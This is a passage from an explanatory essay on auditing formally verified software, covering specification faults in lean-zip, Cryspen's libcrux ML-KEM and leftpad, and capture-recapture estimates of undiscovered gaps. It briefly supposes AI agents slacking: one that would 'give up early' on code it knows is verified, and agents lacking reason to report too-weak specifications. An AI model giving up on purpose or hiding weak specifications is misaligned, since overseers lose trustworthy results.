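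When no person can write the specification, two models could share the work. One could write the precondition and postcondition from the request before any code exists, and the other could add the program and loop invariants without changing those conditions. Wang and colleagues tested part of this approach. Their models first worked out the conditions from the description alone, but could revise them after seeing the code. Across the three models, this raised the number of consistent specifications for faulty programs only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709. The experiment doesn't show whether preventing those revisions would have helped more.

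A fixed specification may be wrong, so the agent needs a way to object. Vero accepts a formal proof that no program can satisfy a specification, and a person then reviews it. This exposes specifications that cannot be met, but an agent has no comparable reason to report one that is too weak.

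## What audits have missed in verified systems

A fault in a verified system can lie in the specification, an assumption, code that the proof leaves out, or the tools that translate, check and run the program. Notional's tautological rule was a specification fault, and QBFT's attacker model was a faulty assumption. Among the tools, Ji lists the formal meaning of the programming language, translation and hardware separately. A specification audit examines only specifications and assumptions, so people usually find the other faults through testing or ordinary code review.

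### Two early studies

In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Goldweber and colleagues report that Fonseca's team found 16 faults, two of them in specifications. The other 14 were in verification tools or in shims, the layers of unverified code that connect a verified core to the network and the operating system. Most of the work was manual and required close reading of each specification, so the systems may well have contained more faults.

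In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. If two compilers translate the same program into machine code that behaves differently, at least one of them is wrong. One of the compilers tested was CompCert, much of which has been formally proved correct. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the tests found no faults in CompCert's verified optimization passes but did find some in its unverified front end. Goldweber and colleagues attribute two CompCert faults from the same tests to specifications that left too much open.

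### Fuzzing a verified compression library

Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. In 2026, a programmer had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, look for faults in lean-zip with fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to detect crashes and misuse of memory. The programmer first removed all theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early on code it knew was verified (kirancodes.me).

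Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105.8 million times. They found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but they led to the discovery of two faults that the proofs did not cover.

The first bug was in the archive parser, which reads ZIP files and has no theorems proved about it. A ZIP file records the size of each compressed item, and the parser requests that much memory without checking whether the file is that large. A 156-byte file with a recorded item size of several exabytes therefore crashes the program. The ordinary `unzip` program handles such files without trouble.

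The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read n bytes into that space, which can overwrite other data in memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

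A second proof checker would not have exposed the runtime fault. Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels, and disagreements between them can reveal that one has accepted a bad proof. But the proofs about lean-zip were valid, and the runtime fault matters only when the program runs.

The result counts in favour of lean-zip, because C programs that read compressed files have had memory faults for decades. It is weaker evidence for the proofs, because Lean prevents most memory faults even in programs without theorems, and the unproved archive parser had none of its own either. The fuzzers also checked for crashes, so they would probably have missed a wrong output that did not cause one.

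The round-trip theorem alone also leaves a gap. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it, even though they compress nothing and no other zlib program could read the output. lean-zip has further theorems about the compression format, so the gap is a reason to read those too rather than a known fault in the library.

### A wrong constant in a cryptographic specification

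ML-KEM is a standard method for two parties to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The company Cryspen implements it in a Rust library called libcrux, which the messaging service Signal uses. In *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (January 2024), Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues described how they used hax, a tool that translates Rust into the verification language F*, to prove that the code never stops with an unexpected error and computes the right results.

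Bhargavan added a new formal specification of ML-KEM to the library in August 2024. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported that one of the specification's formulas had been wrong from the start. Symbolic Software is a security consultancy run by the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi.

The formula concerns decompression. To save space, ML-KEM converts numbers from 0 to 3,328 into shorter numbers of d bits and later scales them back up. For a short number y, the standard requires 3329·y / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can round a division by adding half the divisor before it divides and then dropping the remainder:

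decompress(y) = ⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. That number is half of 3,329, rounded down, so it is the right number to add in compression, which divides by 3,329. Somebody apparently copied it from the compression formula.

| d | y | Cryspen's specification | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,496 | 1,665 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
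| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The formula is wrong for every input at d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, as Symbolic Software states. It also says this of d = 11, but there the two formulas differ by less than one before rounding and give the same result for 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs. A single test that 0 decompresses to 0 would have exposed the error in the formula.

The specification's second fault was in encryption. ML-KEM represents polynomials in two ways, one of which makes multiplication faster. The specification added a polynomial in the fast form to others in the ordinary form without converting it first, so the sum was meaningless.

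In both cases the Rust code was right and the specification was wrong, so a complete proof that the code meets the specification would have failed. But the project's build files configured F* to accept the proofs in the module that links the two, without checking them, so F* did not detect the mismatches.

Symbolic Software also found a false lemma, an intermediate step in a proof. It states that certain 12-bit values, which range from 0 to 4,095, each fit in a single bit. A developer added it in March 2025 to replace a step that the proof had assumed. F* would have rejected the lemma, but the build skips slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no setting in the project that switches them on. Cryspen's status document nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

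### Cryspen's reply

Cryspen's public reply answers earlier findings by Symbolic Software (2026), which criticized libcrux on 5 February 2026 for several faults in unproved code. Bhargavan (2026) published the reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, a week later and acknowledged two faults in the library. One was in fallback code for machines that lack a particular processor instruction, which had never run on the machines he tested. The other was in an unverified wrapper around older code. He wrote that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code", and that Cryspen had begun to revise its documentation to make clearer what it had proved.

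Symbolic Software disclosed the wrong constant in response to that sentence. Whether the error refutes Bhargavan depends on what counts as verified code. The Rust code gave correct results, so the findings do not show a proved program misbehaving, but they do undermine the claim that anyone had proved these parts correct. Bhargavan also wrote that Cryspen re-verifies all the code before accepting any change, which is inconsistent with a build that skips some of the proofs.

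There is independent evidence that the Rust code was right. *Roughly one in twelve* describes a test that compared five ML-KEM libraries, including libcrux, in about 181 million runs. libcrux's results never differed from the others', as they would have if the running code had used a wrong decompression formula. The test can't detect a mistake that all five libraries share, such as every team misreading the same clause of the standard.

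Cryspen has since repaired several other faults. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that Cryspen fixed two in ML-DSA, a signature scheme in the same library, on 4 March and credited the discoverer. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, Cryspen filed its own security advisories later that month for faults that Kobeissi had reported. The post sides strongly with Kobeissi, but it quotes Bhargavan conceding that "we did not do great with these advisories". These accounts do not mention a correction to the ML-KEM specification.

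In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts 13 faults in libcrux and a second Cryspen library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unproved code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Three were the ML-KEM faults, and the fourth was a wrong description of how a processor instruction multiplies, which proofs about ML-DSA relied on. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reports that Cryspen's and Amazon's projects differ in how well they document their proofs and how regularly they run them.

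### Proofs about a different program

hax translates Rust into F* in 35 steps, and nobody has proved that these steps preserve the program's meaning. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) presents five short programs that exploit differences between the Rust code and its translation. Three of them passed full verification:

- **Overflow.** In the F* version, an addition whose result is too large stops the program. Rust does the same in test builds, but in release builds the result silently wraps around to a small number. The proof covers a correct answer or a stop, so it does not cover the wrong answer that users could get.
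- **A false assumption.** One line sets a bit that it should clear, and the next tells F* to assume that the bit is clear. These contradict each other, so F* accepts every later claim in the function.
- **A missing definition.** The cipher ChaCha20 rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The F* library does not define what a rotation computes, so a program that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 would verify equally well.

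Symbolic Software wrote these programs to demonstrate the gaps, so the errors in them are not faults in Cryspen's products. Ordinary tests would catch the wrong rotations, and a developer would have to write the false assumption. Symbolic Software also confirmed that hax works on simpler code, where F* checks for overflow and rejects functions that violate their postconditions.

A verifier can avoid such gaps by working on the program that runs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's library from its unmodified machine code, so people don't have to trust the translation or the compiler. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. Those 26,000 lines still need an audit, and they are more than twice as long as seL4's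 verified C code.

Verifying a separate model of a program is usually easier than verifying the program itself, but the program can diverge from the model. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* uses a feature of the Monad blockchain to show that such a proof can catch flaws in a design but miss bugs where the implementation differs. The company also verifies C++ code directly, and one of those proofs exposed a fault that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

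### Leftpad

The leftpad function adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length, so padding "7" with zeros to length 3 gives "007". The programmer Hillel Wayne runs a collection of formally verified versions of leftpad. In *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025), he discusses a critic's argument that most of them have bugs.

The critic's example is a Hebrew letter with several small marks attached. A reader sees one character, but the computer stores the letter and each mark separately and counts them all. The verified Lean version therefore adds too few dashes, and the result does not line up with the text around it.

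The programs do satisfy their specification, which requires the length of the result to be the larger of the requested length and the original length. But people want leftpad to make text line up on the screen, and length is only a rough substitute for that. Wayne gives two reasons why nobody proved the stronger property. It would be hard to prove, because the core Unicode standard for text runs to 1,243 pages. It may also be impossible to state, because five copies of "|" are narrower than five copies of "M" in many fonts.

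An auditor would miss the problem if they tried only English words, or if they tried Hebrew but measured the result with the same length function. The test's expected answer has to come from somebody who has looked at the screen.

Wayne also shows that it isn't always clear where a fault lies. People once proved binary search correct for unlimited whole numbers, but in many programming languages a large sum overflows. The fault could be classified as a wrong specification or as a false assumption that sums never overflow. The repair may be the same either way, but counts of faults by location depend partly on how people classify such cases.

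### Where the faults lay

In the three studies with countable faults, most were outside the specifications and proofs.

| Verified systems | Faults | In specifications or proofs | In unproved code or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| lean-zip | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 13 | 4 | 9 |

Bhargavan describes a similar pattern in HACL*, an older cryptographic library he helped develop. The library consists of 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unproved C. In nine years, the developers twice found faults in the specifications, but users more often found faults in the unproved C.

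This suggests that an engineer with limited time should look closely at the unproved code, which is often small. But these counts probably understate the share of faults that are in specifications. A fault in running code makes a program crash or give wrong answers, so someone will probably report it. The wrong ML-KEM constant did not affect users and remained in the specification for 18 months. A specification that is too weak can also go unnoticed as long as the program behaves well. Researchers also find faults where they look for them, and fuzzing lean-zip could not have revealed a gap in its theorems.

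### What share of the gaps an audit finds

The recall of an audit is the number of real gaps it finds divided by the number that exist. FAST confirmed 34 omissions in two projects, and IronSpec confirmed ten faults in six, but neither audit's recall can be calculated because nobody knows how many gaps the specifications contained.

An auditor can estimate recall, the share of gaps found, by having a colleague plant some in the specification, as in a loophole search. The estimate is accurate only if real gaps are as easy to find as planted ones. Suppose the colleague plants 20 gaps, and the auditor finds 16 of them along with 12 real ones. If the auditor also finds 80% of the real gaps, there were 15 and three remain. But if real gaps are harder to find and the auditor finds only 40% of them, there were 30 and 18 remain.

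Real gaps are probably harder to find than planted ones. Someone planting a gap usually deletes or changes a condition in a good specification, which leaves a single, well-defined hole of a kind they already know about. A real gap often comes from a requirement that nobody considered. For example, deleting the length condition from leftpad's specification would produce an obvious fault, but finding it would not show whether the auditor could notice that length is the wrong thing to measure. Real gaps have also survived at least the author's own reading, which planted ones have not.

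### Estimating what remains

Capture-recapture estimates the total without planting anything. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later check what share of a second catch carries a mark. Software engineers adapted the method to inspections, with independent reviewers in place of the two catches.

Suppose two auditors examine the same specification separately. The first finds 12 gaps, the second finds 10, and five gaps appear on both lists. The second auditor found five of the first auditor's 12, which suggests a recall of 5/12, or about 42%. If the second auditor's 10 gaps are 42% of the total, there are about 24 gaps. In general, if the auditors find n₁ and n₂ gaps with m in common, the estimated total is

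N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m = 12 · 10 / 5 = 24

Together the auditors have found 12 + 10 − 5 = 17 different gaps, so about seven remain.

With such small numbers, the estimate is rough. If the auditors had shared four gaps instead of five, it would be 30, and with six it would be 20. If they share none, the formula divides by zero. Statisticians therefore often use a corrected version,

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

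which gives about 23 here. Its standard error is about 4.5, so the data are compatible with anything from the 17 gaps already found to about 32.

The method assumes that gaps the first auditor found are no more or less likely than others to appear on the second auditor's list. This is rarely true of specifications, because some gaps are easier for everyone to see. Suppose a specification has 20 easy gaps, which each auditor has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each auditor finds 18 gaps, and 13 of these are on both lists. The estimate is then 18 · 18 / 13, or about 25 gaps, although there are 40.

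The error is worse if neither auditor can find some of the gaps. In the original example, there might be 16 more gaps that depend on a requirement both auditors misunderstood. The auditors would still find 12 and 10 gaps, with 5 in common, and the estimate would still be 24, but the true number would be 40. No calculation based on the two lists can reveal the difference. Two copies of the same language model are therefore a poor choice of auditors, because their lists would overlap heavily and make the audit look almost complete.

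Choosing auditors with different methods reduces this problem but can cause the opposite one, an estimate that is too high. If one auditor checks only preconditions and the other only postconditions, they will find few of the same gaps even if both are thorough. The estimate will also be too high if they describe the same gap in different words and nobody notices, or if their lists include false alarms.

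The AuXSpec study of paired postconditions gives a rough example with real data. Its human reader found 12 of the 14 confirmed errors, including nine that the proofs could not have caught. If the proofs caught the other five confirmed errors, three were found by both methods, and the formula gives an estimated total of 12 · 5 / 3 = 20 errors, including six that neither method found.

That figure assumes that the reader notices misunderstandings, which the proofs can't catch, as reliably as slips such as missing brackets. If the reader is better at noticing misunderstandings, 20 is too high. If the reader shared some of the misunderstandings, both methods missed those, and 20 may be too low.
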